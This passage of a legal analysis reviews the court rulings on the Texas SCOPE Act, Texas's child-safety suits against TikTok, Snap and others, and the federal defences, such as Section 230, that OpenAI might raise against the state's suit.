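Students Engaged in Advancing Texas, a coalition of students from middle school to college, sued on August 16, 2024. The other plaintiffs were M.F., a 16-year-old who used social media for debate research, among other things; Brandon Closson, an adult who posted about living with bipolar disorder; and the Ampersand Group, an Austin agency that made public-service advertisements.

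In the trade groups' case, Paxton argued that companies could not sue over their users' free speech and that the users could sue for themselves. When some users did sue, in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton*, he argued that they had no right to either, because the Act regulates only companies. Pitman noted the contradiction and let the case go ahead.

On February 7, 2025, he blocked section 509.053 and section 509.056(1) again, along with three provisions that his first order had not touched:

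- the ban on targeted advertising to known minors, section 509.052(2)(D)
- the duty to try to stop advertisers from targeting known minors with products or activities that are illegal for them, section 509.055
- age verification for services with a large share of sexual material, section 509.057

Paxton offered plenty of evidence that social media harms teenagers, but no reason to single out targeted advertising on the services the Act covers. Under the ban, a teenager could still see targeted ads on a sports or shopping site, or on a social network if a parent allowed it. The ban also seemed to cover ads that nobody objected to, such as a university's post about scholarships. Paxton agreed that restricting those would be absurd and asked Pitman to read the ban as limited to paid advertising. Pitman refused because the legislature had not written "paid" into the ban.

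The judge found section 509.055 too vague because, like the filtering requirement, it relies on the words "facilitate" and "promote." Paxton barely defended section 509.057, conceding that it "realistically shares the same fate" as section 509.053.

The second order also protected more parties than the first. In August 2024, Pitman barred Paxton from enforcing the filtering requirement "against Plaintiffs and their members." His February 2025 order had no such limit, so Paxton could not enforce the five provisions against anyone, including OpenAI.

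Pitman refused to block two sets of provisions that the students had challenged: age registration under section 509.051 and the rules on verified parents in sections 509.101 to 509.103. Their lawyer, Adam Sieff, therefore overstated the result when he said, in a statement published by the free speech group FIRE, that the court had blocked "every substantive provision of the SCOPE Act we challenged." The students had not challenged the parental tools, the limits on minors' data or the ban on purchases, and the order left those in place, as the Tyler Morning Telegraph's *Federal judge blocks parts of Texas law aimed at protecting minors* reported.

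### Why age registration survived

Pitman explained in a footnote that he did not block age registration because the students had not shown that typing in an age, by itself, stops anyone from speaking or reading. It could do so when combined with rules that keep minors away from content, but he was blocking those rules. He also left the proof-of-parenthood requirement in place because the students had not shown that checking who someone's parent is violates the Constitution when the advertising ban is not in force.

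This reasoning depends on the other blocks staying in place. The appeals court has since lifted the block on the advertising ban, so a provider now has to verify a parent before it can show a known minor targeted ads. A new challenger could argue that requiring proof of parenthood does burden speech, which makes Pitman's footnote weaker support for Texas than it was in 2025. The argument would not be very strong for OpenAI, because the company says it shows no ads to accounts it identifies as under 18.

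For age registration, the footnote still answers the objection fairly well. Registering as a minor on ChatGPT mostly leads to limits on data and purchases and some tools for parents, none of which directly stops a teenager from reading anything. If Texas could enforce the filtering requirement against OpenAI, a registered age would determine what a user may see, and the footnote would no longer answer the objection.

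### The Supreme Court on age verification

Section 509.057 was back in effect within eighteen months because of a case about a different Texas law. H.B. 1181, also from 2023, requires websites to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. Pornography companies and their trade association challenged the law, and the Supreme Court upheld it 6–3 in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* on June 27, 2025.

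The main dispute was over how strictly courts should review such a law. The challengers wanted strict scrutiny, which Pitman had applied to section 509.057 four months earlier. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. He reasoned that states may keep sexual material of this kind from minors, and that this power includes the power to ask for proof of age. He considered the burden on adults incidental because they have a right to see the material but no right to avoid showing their age.

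Section 509.057 is so similar to H.B. 1181 that the students stopped defending their injunction against it, and the appeals court then lifted the injunction. Stempel wrote for Reuters that the court had upheld the age-verification requirement. That is right in effect, but the judges did not have to analyse the section at any length because the students were no longer defending the injunction.

The decision does not give Texas a general power to require age checks on ChatGPT. Thomas's reasoning starts from material that minors have no right to see, but teenagers have a right to receive most of what they ask a chatbot for, such as help with algebra or advice about a friend. A law that required them to prove their age first would raise a different constitutional question.

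### Why the students lost on appeal

Paxton appealed both of Pitman's orders to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit. The court combined the cases and ruled on July 24, 2026. Judge Dana Douglas wrote the main opinion.

She dealt with the students first, mostly on the ground of standing. People can sue in federal court only over their own injuries, and only if the defendant caused them and the court can remedy them. A future injury can count, but it has to be more than a guess. The students and their co-plaintiffs feared that the Act would lead companies such as Instagram to remove their posts or hide posts they wanted to read. Their claimed injury therefore depended on what companies outside the case would do.

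Douglas took her test from *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), in which the Supreme Court rejected a suit over federal officials' contacts with social media companies. The students had to show a substantial risk that at least one platform would soon restrict at least one plaintiff's speech because of the Act. She went through their evidence and found it too speculative:

- The student coalition pointed to two of its own posts that mentioned bullying and suicide. Douglas saw no proof that platforms would remove every post containing those words.
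- M.F. worried about songs that mention self-harm, and about losing targeted ads like one that had helped him find a particular kind of pants. He named no specific speaker whom the Act would keep him from hearing.
- Ampersand had given up a grant to advertise for Sandy Hook Promise, a school-safety nonprofit. Douglas considered this a harm the agency had inflicted on itself, because it had not shown that platforms would block such ads.
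- Closson cited posts including a joke video of a gorilla drinking beer, which he used to describe a last binge before getting sober. Douglas thought his posts plainly tried to help people and were unlikely to count as promoting substance abuse.

The students' best evidence was a YouTube executive's statement from the trade groups' case. The executive had said that the company might have to take an "overinclusive approach" to moderation, because the only safe course was to stop showing known minors anything that mentioned self-harm. Douglas replied that what YouTube "may" do is little evidence of what it will do.

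That standard is demanding because companies have little reason to commit publicly to over-blocking before a law takes effect. Users who want to stop the law in advance will seldom have better evidence than this. However, the students could not name an earlier case in which a court had let people challenge a law that did not apply to them on the ground that it might chill their speech. Douglas sent the case back to Pitman without dismissing it and noted that the students might be able to fix the problem.

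OpenAI would not have the students' problem with standing, because Texas has sued it under the Act and a defendant does not need standing to argue that a law is invalid.

In discussing Ampersand, Douglas also doubted Pitman's broad reading of the advertising ban. The SCOPE Act does not define "targeted advertising," but another Texas law limits the term to ads based on personal data gathered over time and across other platforms. She thought that definition fitted the context, since the ban appears in a list of privacy rules. Under that definition, if ChatGPT showed a running shoe ad because a user asked about marathons, the ad would probably not be targeted advertising, even if the user were a known minor. Douglas did not have to decide the question, but her reading would help OpenAI if the company ever began showing ads to teenagers.

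### Filtering audiences and filtering content

The trade groups had standing because the Act regulates their members directly. They won on Section 230 because Douglas held that this federal law preempts, or overrides, the Act's monitoring-and-filtering requirement.

Under Fifth Circuit precedent, enforcing a legal duty treats an Internet company as a publisher if the company could comply only by monitoring, altering or removing other people's content. Section 230 forbids such enforcement. Section 509.053 fails this test because it orders companies to list content, look for it and block it.

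Paxton relied on the Fifth Circuit's own 2024 decision in the H.B. 1181 case, which held that Section 230 does not preempt age verification requirements for pornography sites. The court distinguished liability for harm caused by users' content from liability for disobeying a statute. Paxton argued that section 509.053 imposes the second kind, since a company can violate it before any child is harmed.

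Douglas answered by quoting the same decision: "publishers do not filter audiences; they filter content." A pornography site that checks ages restricts who can enter but doesn't change its videos. Under section 509.053, a social network that admits a 15-year-old must then decide, post by post, what she may see, which is editorial work that Section 230 protects.

Two features of the statute made Paxton's position harder to defend because they suggest that the legislature was concerned with harm from content. The title of section 509.053 describes a duty to prevent harm, and section 509.152 lets parents of minors "affected by" a violation sue for an injunction or a declaration, but not for money. If Paxton were right, a state could also enforce any claim that Section 230 forbids by rewriting it as a statutory duty.

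The distinction between audiences and content also helps classify the Act's other provisions. A company can ask for a user's age, verify a parent, limit a child's hours and refuse to sell the child's data without reading any posts, so Section 230 is a poor defense against those requirements, even if it helps OpenAI elsewhere. Douglas did not rule on these provisions, but her test clearly favors Texas on them.

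The judge acknowledged that the result might make Section 230 look like a "get-out-of-jail free card," a phrase she took from Justice Thomas. She also quoted another judge's remark that Congress had "grabbed a bazooka to swat [a] fly." But she thought a court could not ignore Section 230's broad wording.

Because she decided the case under Section 230, she did not rule on the First Amendment or vagueness, so Pitman's views on both remain those of one trial judge. She said in a footnote that negligence or product-defect claims might be decided differently, since they may concern how a company built its service and not what its users posted.

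### Judge Ho's dissent

Judge James Ho agreed with lifting the injunction that the students had won. He would have lifted the trade groups' injunction too.

Ho's argument depends on one word in Section 230, which protects a company from being treated as the publisher of information provided by "another" but does not protect the company's own speech. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court held that when a platform selects and arranges other people's posts, the resulting feed is the platform's own expression. Ho concluded that choosing what to show a child is the company's speech, even if every post came from someone else.

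Ho compared a platform to a public library. Lending *Moby-Dick* does not make Captain Ahab's words the library's own, but the library does express something through its choice of books. Similarly, Ho wrote, the company uses its own algorithm to select other people's posts for a child's feed.

He thought the Act regulates only the selection. A company that has taken the required steps is not liable if a harmful post slips through. Similarly, he wrote, a parent is not necessarily negligent when a child misbehaves.

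Ho also complained, following Thomas, that platforms call their feeds their own protected speech when a state regulates them, but other people's speech when somebody sues over them. He cited *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania and nearby states, held that Section 230 does not protect TikTok's recommendations because they are TikTok's own expression. He also argued that the Fifth Circuit had already moved in that direction in a 2024 decision that cited *Anderson*.

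Douglas called this a "false choice." In her view, the First Amendment protects a company's editorial decisions from the government, and Section 230 protects the same decisions from liability over other people's content. When a newspaper editor chooses which letters to print, the choice is the paper's own expression, but the letters are still other people's words. She considered *Anderson* mistaken on this point.

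Douglas has the stronger argument about this statute. Ho's distinction might work for a law about how a feed ranks posts, but section 509.053 goes further by requiring a company to list forbidden content and block it. It is hard to describe a duty to block a post as unrelated to publishing it. Ho's theory also creates a First Amendment problem for Texas. If selecting posts is the company's own speech, then the Act dictates what a private speaker may say, which courts are especially reluctant to allow. Ho answered briefly that states have a "profound interest" in protecting children's innocence. He would have asked the Texas Supreme Court to clarify the Act before anyone ruled on whether it is constitutional.

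His complaint that companies benefit from taking contradictory positions is harder to dismiss, and it would apply more strongly to a company whose software writes the text itself.

### Where each provision stands

The table shows what each ruling did. The last column is based on the petition's allegations as quoted in news reports, because those reports do not list the sections that Texas cites.

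| Provision | August 30, 2024 | February 7, 2025 | July 24, 2026 | Used against OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and coverage, 509.001–002 | In force | In force | Not reviewed | Yes, the count depends on them |
| Age registration, 509.051 | In force | In force | Not reviewed | Apparently |
| Limits on data, location and purchases, 509.052 except (2)(D) | In force | Not challenged | Not reviewed | Apparently, on sharing and selling data |
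| Targeted advertising, 509.052(2)(D) | In force | Blocked | Block lifted | Not reported |
| Monitoring and filtering, 509.053 and 509.056(1) | Blocked for the trade groups and their members | Blocked for everyone | Trade groups' block upheld, general block lifted | Not reported |
| Parental tools, 509.054 | In force | Not challenged | Not reviewed | Yes |
| Ads for things illegal for minors, 509.055 | In force | Blocked | Block lifted | Not reported |
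| Explaining algorithms to users, 509.056(2) | In force | Not challenged | Not reviewed | Not reported |
| Age verification, 509.057 | Not challenged | Blocked | Block lifted | Unclear |
| Proof of parenthood, 509.101 | In force | In force | Not reviewed | Yes |
| Parents' access to data, 509.103 | In force | In force | Not reviewed | Not reported |

No judge in these cases has blocked the provisions that Texas most clearly uses. It is uncertain whether Texas also relies on section 509.057, which is very unlikely to cover a general-purpose chatbot. The July ruling removed the injunction that would have stopped the state from trying to use that section.

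Section 509.056(2) requires a covered provider that uses algorithms to suggest, promote or rank information for known minors to publish a clear overview of how those algorithms work and what personal information they use. The duty could well apply to ChatGPT, which recommends products and ranks web pages when it searches. The trade groups failed to have the whole Act blocked, and the students did not challenge this duty. OpenAI could probably comply easily, because the duty requires only an overview and section 509.058 protects trade secrets.

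### Whom the remaining injunction protects

Dinzeo (2026), in *Fifth Circuit revives parts of Texas youth online-safety law*, reported that the court's July ruling blocked Texas from requiring social media companies to filter harmful content. Texas Policy Research's *Fifth Circuit Blocks Key SCOPE Act Provision* likewise reported that Texas cannot require certain platforms to do so. Both reports reflect the court's reasoning fairly, but they are too broad about who can rely on the part of the injunction that survived.

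The August 2024 injunction remains in effect, but it protects only CCIA, NetChoice and their members. The Fifth Circuit lifted the injunction that protected everyone. A company outside the two trade groups therefore has a very good precedent but no court order stopping Texas from suing it under section 509.053.

It is unclear whether OpenAI belongs to CCIA or NetChoice. Pitman and Douglas both name Google, Meta, X and the owners of Snapchat, Pinterest and Nextdoor as members, but only as examples. OpenAI has joined TechNet and BSA, two trade associations that did not bring the case. If it belongs to CCIA or NetChoice, it could ask Pitman to enforce the injunction. If it joined after August 2024, Texas might object that the order protects only companies that were members at the time, though Pitman's wording contains no such limit.

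Membership would give OpenAI only limited protection, because the injunction covers only sections 509.053 and 509.056(1). Texas could go on with its claims about parents and age registration. It could also keep arguing under its first count that OpenAI misled people about how safe ChatGPT is for teenagers, because that claim does not enforce the SCOPE Act. The order binds only the attorney general and those who work for him, so a parent who sued under section 509.152 would not be violating it.

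If OpenAI is not a member and Texas added a filtering claim, the company would have to raise Section 230 in Collin County. Texas state courts do not have to follow the Fifth Circuit, even on questions of federal law, though they would normally take its decision seriously. The state's lawyers could use Ho's dissent to argue against following it.

Pitman's general injunction began in February 2025 and would have lasted until at least the middle of August 2026, because an appeals court's ruling normally takes effect about three weeks after the judges issue it. If the Act covers ChatGPT only from November 2025, when group chats arrived, the injunction was in place for roughly nine of the eleven months before Texas sued. Courts have not settled whether a state can seek penalties for what a company did while an injunction protected it, once a higher court has lifted that injunction. OpenAI would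 argue that a state cannot.

### After July 2026

The losing side on each issue could ask the Fifth Circuit to rehear the case, normally within 14 days, or could, within 90 days, ask the Supreme Court to take it. The Supreme Court deadline fell on October 22, 2026, the day before Texas sued OpenAI. A justice can extend that deadline by up to 60 days, and a request for rehearing would have pushed it back further. It is unclear whether Texas, the trade groups or the students took any of these steps.

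Texas had some reason to seek Supreme Court review. The Fifth and Third Circuits now disagree about whether choosing content counts as a company's own speech under Section 230, and the Supreme Court often takes cases to settle such disagreements. Justice Thomas has said he wants the Court to look at the issue. But the Court could wait for a case with a final judgment, since this one reached the Fifth Circuit before trial.

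Both lawsuits otherwise go back to Pitman. The trade groups can try to make their temporary injunction permanent, and could offer the evidence he found missing in 2024 against the parental tools and data limits. The students can try again to show standing, perhaps with examples of posts that a platform has removed because of the Act. Even if they succeed, they may not get another order that protects everyone, because the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that federal judges generally may not issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need.

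Paxton's departure in January 2027 will not end either case. The plaintiffs sued him in his official capacity, so his successor will replace him as the defendant, and the injunction on section 509.053 will bind the new attorney general too.

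## How Texas used the Act before OpenAI

Paxton began using the SCOPE Act while the federal cases were still pending. He sued TikTok on October 3, 2024, about a month after the law took effect, and Snap, which owns Snapchat, in February 2026. Both suits include the claim about proof of parenthood that Texas now makes against OpenAI. Neither is known to have led to a ruling on that claim.

### The first suit against TikTok

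Texas filed its first SCOPE Act petition, against TikTok, in Galveston County. The petition was 14 pages long, according to Kelley Drye's *Texas AG Sues TikTok in First Lawsuit Brought Under SCOPE Act*, about a fifth the length of the one against OpenAI. Texas alleged that TikTok broke several of the Act's rules, including the one on verifying parents. TikTok already had parental controls called Family Pairing, which link a parent's account to a teenager's, but Texas argued that they were not good enough.

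The state also accused TikTok of sharing and selling minors' personal information without a parent's approval. The company denied the accusations within hours (Salhotra, 2024, *Ken Paxton sues TikTok for violating new Texas social media law*).

A Galveston judge later moved the case to Austin, according to MLex's *TikTok suit by Texas over kids' privacy transferred to court in Austin*. The DTPA lets the state sue in any county where a company has done business or, if both sides agree, in Travis County, which includes Austin. OpenAI could try to move its own case out of Collin County, but it would have trouble arguing that it does no business there.

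In October 2025, a Travis County judge refused to dismiss the TikTok suit. TikTok appealed to the Fifteenth Court of Appeals, a statewide court that hears most appeals in cases involving the state, and asked it to pause the suit during the appeal. The appeals court denied the pause 2–1 on December 22, as Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Denied Pause During Appeal in Texas Child Safety Case* (2025) reported. Chief Justice Scott Brister dissented.

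TikTok lost its appeal on January 8, 2026. In a two-paragraph opinion, the court said TikTok had not shown that the trial judge was wrong. It rejected TikTok's argument that the Act denies companies fair notice, according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Denied Relief in Texas Child Online Security Law Dispute* (2026). No later ruling or settlement in the case is known.

This short opinion may matter to OpenAI because an appeal in its case would probably go to the same court. OpenAI would have a harder time arguing there that the whole Act is too vague to enforce. Its narrower argument, about fair notice to a chatbot company, would be less affected because TikTok is plainly a social network. The opinion allowed Texas to keep trying to prove its claims but did not decide that TikTok had violated anything.

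### The second suit against TikTok

Texas sued TikTok again in January 2025, this time over how the company marketed its app to families. On September 10, 2026, Judge Cory Liu of Travis County ruled that TikTok had violated the DTPA. He granted summary judgment, which means he thought the evidence was clear enough to decide liability without a jury.

Reuters' *Texas judge rules TikTok misled users on child safety feature* (2026) describes two deceptions. TikTok told users it would remove content that violated its Community Guidelines, but its internal rules classed some of that content as "hard to find" rather than "do not allow," so it stayed on the platform. TikTok also promoted its Restricted Mode setting as a way to filter out unsuitable material, and Texas showed that minors could still see it with the setting on. Paxton's office expected the court to schedule a trial on penalties in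 October, but no trial date has been reported.

This ruling was a victory under the DTPA, not the SCOPE Act. Stan (2026), in *A Texas judge has found TikTok liable for misleading parents*, wrote that the claims were brought under both laws. But MLex's *TikTok violated state consumer protection law, Texas judge says* (2026) mentions only the DTPA, as does Reuters. The state's request for the ruling also relied on the DTPA, according to Swift (2026), in *Texas seeks summary judgment that TikTok content moderation was deceptive*. Stan seems to have combined the two TikTok suits.

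The ruling therefore helps Texas more with its first count against OpenAI. The state won by comparing TikTok's public promises with its internal documents and with what the app did. It could try the same with OpenAI's advertisements about teen protections. But OpenAI's promises are more cautious than TikTok's, and Liu's decision does not bind a judge in Collin County.

### Character.AI and fourteen other companies

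Texas seems to have first used the Act against a chatbot maker in the investigations that Paxton announced in December 2024, two months after the first TikTok suit. The Texas Attorney General wrote in the announcement, "The protections of these laws extend to how minors interact with AI products."

That claim is open to challenge under the SCOPE Act because of the Act's social-interaction test. It is much safer under the state's data privacy law, which the announcement also cited and which has no such test.

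Texas is not known to have later sued Character.AI or settled with it under the SCOPE Act. In August 2025 Paxton opened another inquiry into the company, and into Meta's AI Studio, over chatbots that allegedly posed as mental health services. By November 2026 Character.AI was in bankruptcy, where a judge appointed a privacy ombudsman because the company's privacy policy was ambiguous, according to Crowell & Moring. Bankruptcy does not normally stop a state from enforcing its consumer laws, but Texas has less reason to sue a company that may be unable to pay. Texas is therefore unlikely to get a ruling on chatbots from a Character.AI case before it needs one against OpenAI.

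The announcement names only Discord, Instagram and Reddit among the other fourteen companies. Texas later sued Discord and settled a child safety case with Meta, Instagram's owner, though it is unclear whether the Meta case grew out of the investigation. No result for Reddit is known.

### Snap

The suit against Snap is the closest model for the one against OpenAI. Texas filed both in Collin County under the DTPA and the SCOPE Act. The Texas Attorney General's *Plaintiff's Original Petition* (2026) against Snap, filed on February 11, alleges violations of sections 509.052 (minors' data and purchases), 509.054 (parental tools) and 509.101 (proof of parenthood). The state's reported claims about OpenAI's treatment of parents fit the same sections.

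Much of the petition is about marketing. Snap gave Snapchat a "12+" rating in Apple's App Store and described drug references, nudity and profanity on the app as "infrequent/mild." Texas alleges that such content is common and that Snap recommends it to 13-year-olds.

Snapchat also has a chatbot, My AI, which the petition says users message just as they do a friend. FOX 4's *Texas sues Snapchat alleging addictive design and child safety violations* lists My AI among the features that Texas says encourage children to use the app daily. Texas doesn't need to show that My AI is social, because it is part of an app that obviously is. If a judge held that the Act covers everything in Snapchat, including My AI, Texas could cite that ruling to argue that group chats bring all of ChatGPT under the Act. OpenAI would reply that Snapchat is a social network, unlike ChatGPT, which is a chatbot with group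 chats added.

In a footnote to its Snap petition, Texas notes that a federal court blocked sections 509.053 and 509.056(1) in August 2024, and says it does not allege violations of either. Texas had little choice, because Snap belongs to the trade groups that won the order. Texas may have also left out a claim about filtering harmful content against OpenAI because of the order, even if OpenAI is not a member of those groups. That would explain why published accounts of the OpenAI suit don't mention one.

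Texas has continued to defend the filtering requirement, asking the Fifth Circuit in August 2026 to reconsider its ruling, according to MLex's *Texas asks US appeals court to revisit challenge to SCOPE Act* (2026). The state argued that the Act regulates social media companies' "own speech and expressive products," much as Judge Ho had argued in dissent. It is unclear whether the court has answered. A timely request normally delays when a ruling takes effect, so Pitman's wider 2025 injunction may have lasted past August.

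In the Snap petition, Texas also describes Snapchat's terms of service as a contract that both sides perform each time the user opens the app, in order to show that a Texas court has jurisdiction. Texas could say the same about ChatGPT and argue that the Act's rules on agreements with minors cover accounts older than the Act. The argument is not very strong, because the Act refers to entering into a contract, which is different from performing one.

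### Discord, Roblox and Meta

Texas sued Discord in Collin County on May 22, 2026, after an investigation that began in 2024 and that Paxton widened in October 2025. Texas Policy Research's *Texas Sues Discord Over Child Safety and Online Predator Allegations* says the suit centers on the DTPA, while The Texas Tribune reported that Paxton was using the surviving parts of the SCOPE Act. Both can be right, since the state alleges deception and also seeks age verification for all users under the SCOPE Act. It is unclear whether the petition has a separate SCOPE Act count.

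Texas's request for age verification was odd because, at the time, Pitman's 2025 order still barred the state from enforcing section 509.057, the Act's only rule on verifying users' ages. Discord replied that the suit misrepresents its platform, that about 80% of its users are adults, and that it requires users to be at least 13.

Texas's suit against the gaming platform Roblox seems to rely on more general laws than the SCOPE Act. Texas alleges that Roblox lies to parents about how quickly its moderators remove harmful material after a complaint. On March 6, 2026, Judge Sherine Thomas let that claim proceed but dismissed a claim that Roblox was a common nuisance. Bloomberg Law's *Roblox Must Face False Statement Claim in Texas Trafficking Suit* (2026), which reported the ruling, mentions no SCOPE Act claim.

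In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay Texas over $1 billion and to adopt stricter age verification, a daily two-hour limit for teenagers, no notifications during school hours by default and a nighttime mode that restricts teenagers' access. *Meta to pay Texas $1 billion in child safety case* (Klibanoff, 2026) does not mention the SCOPE Act. Some of the terms go further than the Act, which lets parents limit a child's time but does not require the company to set a limit. A settlement does not interpret a law, so OpenAI could fairly argue that Meta's promises do not show what OpenAI's own duties are.

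In May 2026, Texas also sued Netflix over data collection and addictive design, and Meta and WhatsApp over the privacy of messages. Crowell & Moring describes both suits as DTPA cases. Paxton can evidently sue technology companies without using the SCOPE Act, even in cases about children.

| Company | Filed | Legal basis | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, parental controls and data | October 2024 | SCOPE Act | Court refused to dismiss; TikTok's appeal failed |
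| TikTok, safety claims | January 2025 | DTPA | TikTok liable; penalties undecided |
| Roblox | November 2025 | False statements and nuisance; no SCOPE Act claim reported | Nuisance claim dismissed |
| Snap | February 2026 | DTPA and SCOPE Act | None known |
| Netflix | May 2026 | DTPA | None known |
| Meta and WhatsApp, message privacy | May 2026 | DTPA | None known |
| Discord | May 2026 | DTPA, with age verification sought under the SCOPE Act | None known |
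| Meta, child safety | Unclear | Unclear | Settled for over $1 billion |

### The TikTok and OpenAI claims compared

The table compares the first TikTok suit with the SCOPE Act count against OpenAI. It is based on published accounts of both petitions, so it may omit claims from either one.

| Issue | TikTok | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a covered service? | Almost certainly, because users have profiles, post videos and comment | Disputed, and likely to depend on group chats |
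| Proof of parenthood | Texas says TikTok's method is not commercially reasonable | Texas says OpenAI asks for no information at all |
| Parental tools | Texas says Family Pairing is inadequate | Texas says required tools are missing, such as one to restrict data sharing |
| Sharing and selling data | Texas alleges that TikTok does both without parents' approval | Reports mention only the missing tool |
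| Users' ages | No claim reported | Texas says free users meet no age check and OpenAI cannot verify paying users' ages |

Of Texas's claims against TikTok, the one about proof of parenthood applies best to OpenAI. Both companies link a parent to a teenager by invitation, and Texas objects in both cases that the link does not show who the adult is. The state may have a stronger case against OpenAI, because OpenAI launched its parental controls in September 2025, after Texas had publicly argued in its October 2024 suit against TikTok that a similar invitation system was illegal. OpenAI could reply that an allegation against another company is not the law, and that when it launched the controls, before ChatGPT had group chats, it had good reason to think the Act did not cover ChatGPT.

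The claim about data fits OpenAI less well. TikTok makes most of its money from targeted advertising, which gives it a reason to use and share users' data. OpenAI denies selling user data and says it shows minors no ads, so Texas would need evidence that the company shared known minors' information in some other way.

The complaint about age checks, which repeats wording from Florida's case, has no reported counterpart in the TikTok suit.

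A complete victory over TikTok could settle what duties a covered service has to parents, but Texas would still have to prove that the Act covers ChatGPT.

### Who will interpret the parental duties first

No court is known to have decided what makes a method of verifying parents "commercially reasonable," or how much control the tools must give parents. Pitman left both duties in force without saying what a company must do to comply. The Fifteenth Court of Appeals wrote only two paragraphs, so it probably didn't explain them either.

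The first TikTok case is two years older than the OpenAI case, so it may well be decided first. If a court found that Family Pairing adequately verifies parents, OpenAI could argue that its own invitations do too. If the court rejected Family Pairing, OpenAI would struggle to defend a system that asks parents for only a phone number or email address. The Collin County judge would probably have to follow a decision by the Fifteenth Court.

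TikTok may settle before then. Stan notes that TikTok has never let a child safety case reach a jury and recently settled three more suits over teenage addiction. If it settles with Texas too, the first ruling on what parents must prove could come from the Snap or OpenAI case.

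## Federal defences open to OpenAI

Federal law might protect OpenAI even if the SCOPE Act covers ChatGPT and the company has broken some of the Act's rules. OpenAI is not known to have raised a federal defence in Texas, where its only public response has been a press statement, but its arguments in other suits over ChatGPT give some idea of what to expect. Most of those arguments concern what ChatGPT tells people, while the duties Texas most clearly relies on concern accounts, parents and data.

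| Defence | Has OpenAI raised it in Texas? | Has OpenAI raised it elsewhere? | What it might defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 | Not as far as is known | Reportedly, in a California suit over a teenager's suicide | Claims about other people's content, but probably not about ChatGPT's own answers |
| First Amendment | Not as far as is known | Apparently, in a suit over the Florida State shooting | Orders about what ChatGPT may say, or a ban on minors |
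| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) | Not as far as is known | Only to argue that Florida's suit belonged in federal court | Very little |
| Federal action against state AI laws | Not as far as is known | Not as far as is known | Nothing at present |

### Which court will decide

OpenAI began its defence in Florida by moving the case to federal court on July 2, 2026. The state had pleaded only Florida law, but one of its ten counts accuses OpenAI of collecting data from children under 13 without the parental notice and consent that COPPA requires. OpenAI argued that this count raised a question of federal law. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports that Florida called the move "preposterous" and pointed to a paragraph of its complaint disclaiming any federal claim.

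Florida won that argument in September, when a federal judge returned the case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked the state court for a temporary injunction (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). The state wants to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). No ruling on that request is known.

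OpenAI would have even less reason to expect to succeed in moving the Texas case to federal court. The SCOPE Act count does not depend on COPPA, and a federal defence alone does not normally allow a defendant to move a case there. OpenAI also cannot use the rule for disputes between citizens of different states, because a state is not a citizen of itself. A Collin County judge will therefore probably be the first to rule on the company's federal defences.

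OpenAI has set out more of its defences in private suits over the Florida State University shooting. In September it argued that it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October it argued that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. These arguments might help OpenAI where Texas blames it for deaths. They are little use against the SCOPE Act count, which Texas can win without proving that ChatGPT is a product or that it harmed anyone.

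### The Fifth Circuit's change of course

On October 28, 2026, five days after Texas sued OpenAI, the full Fifth Circuit agreed to rehear the challenges to the SCOPE Act and vacated Douglas's July opinion. Her conclusion that Section 230 overrides the Act's monitoring-and-filtering requirement, which had looked like OpenAI's best precedent on Section 230, is therefore no longer precedent.

The full court's rehearing probably helps OpenAI in the short term. A rehearing normally keeps the panel's judgment from taking effect, so both of Pitman's injunctions should still be in force. His 2025 order stops Texas from enforcing the filtering requirement and three other provisions against anyone. Texas would have to wait for the full court to rule, or persuade a judge to narrow the order, before it could bring a filtering claim against OpenAI.

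The longer-term prospects are less good. A majority of the active judges voted for the rehearing that Texas had requested. They may well doubt Douglas's reading of Section 230 and could adopt Judge Ho's instead. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned in September that Ho's approach would undermine platforms' protection, and called the dissent "speech-destructive" (Calvert, 2026, *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas Is Marred*).

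### Who provides ChatGPT's answers?

Section 230 covers only information "provided by another information content provider." The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. If OpenAI is even partly responsible for creating an answer, it is a provider of that answer, and Section 230 does not cover the answer.

OpenAI reportedly listed Section 230 among its defences in November 2025, when it answered a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide. The argument has some logic, because ChatGPT was trained on text by other people and responds only to users' requests. Courts have also protected search engines that automatically display extracts from websites. OpenAI could fairly compare itself to those search engines when ChatGPT searches the web and repeats a passage almost word for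 word.

Section 230 may not cover most of ChatGPT's answers. Texas alleges that ChatGPT told a teenager he could safely mix kratom and Xanax. If so, the teenager asked the question but did not write the answer, and perhaps nobody had written that exact sentence before. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that Section 230 would not protect an AI system that generates its own content. Three months later, Altman told a Senate committee that he did not think Section 230 was the right framework for this technology. His remark does not bind a court, but Texas could cite it.

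The dispute between Douglas and Ho was about selecting and arranging other people's posts, so it may matter less to OpenAI than to Instagram. Even Douglas's broad reading requires someone else to have provided the information, so OpenAI could lose a Section 230 argument over ChatGPT's own answers whichever judge the full court follows.

OpenAI's strongest Section 230 argument would be about group chats, which are also the feature most likely to bring ChatGPT under the SCOPE Act. If a classmate bullied Becca in a group chat, the messages would come from the classmate, so Section 230 would probably bar a claim that OpenAI should have removed them.

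### Duties that do not depend on content

Section 230 would probably not defeat the age-verification and parental-control claims, even if third parties wrote everything on ChatGPT, because the duties at issue do not require OpenAI to monitor, alter or remove anyone's content.

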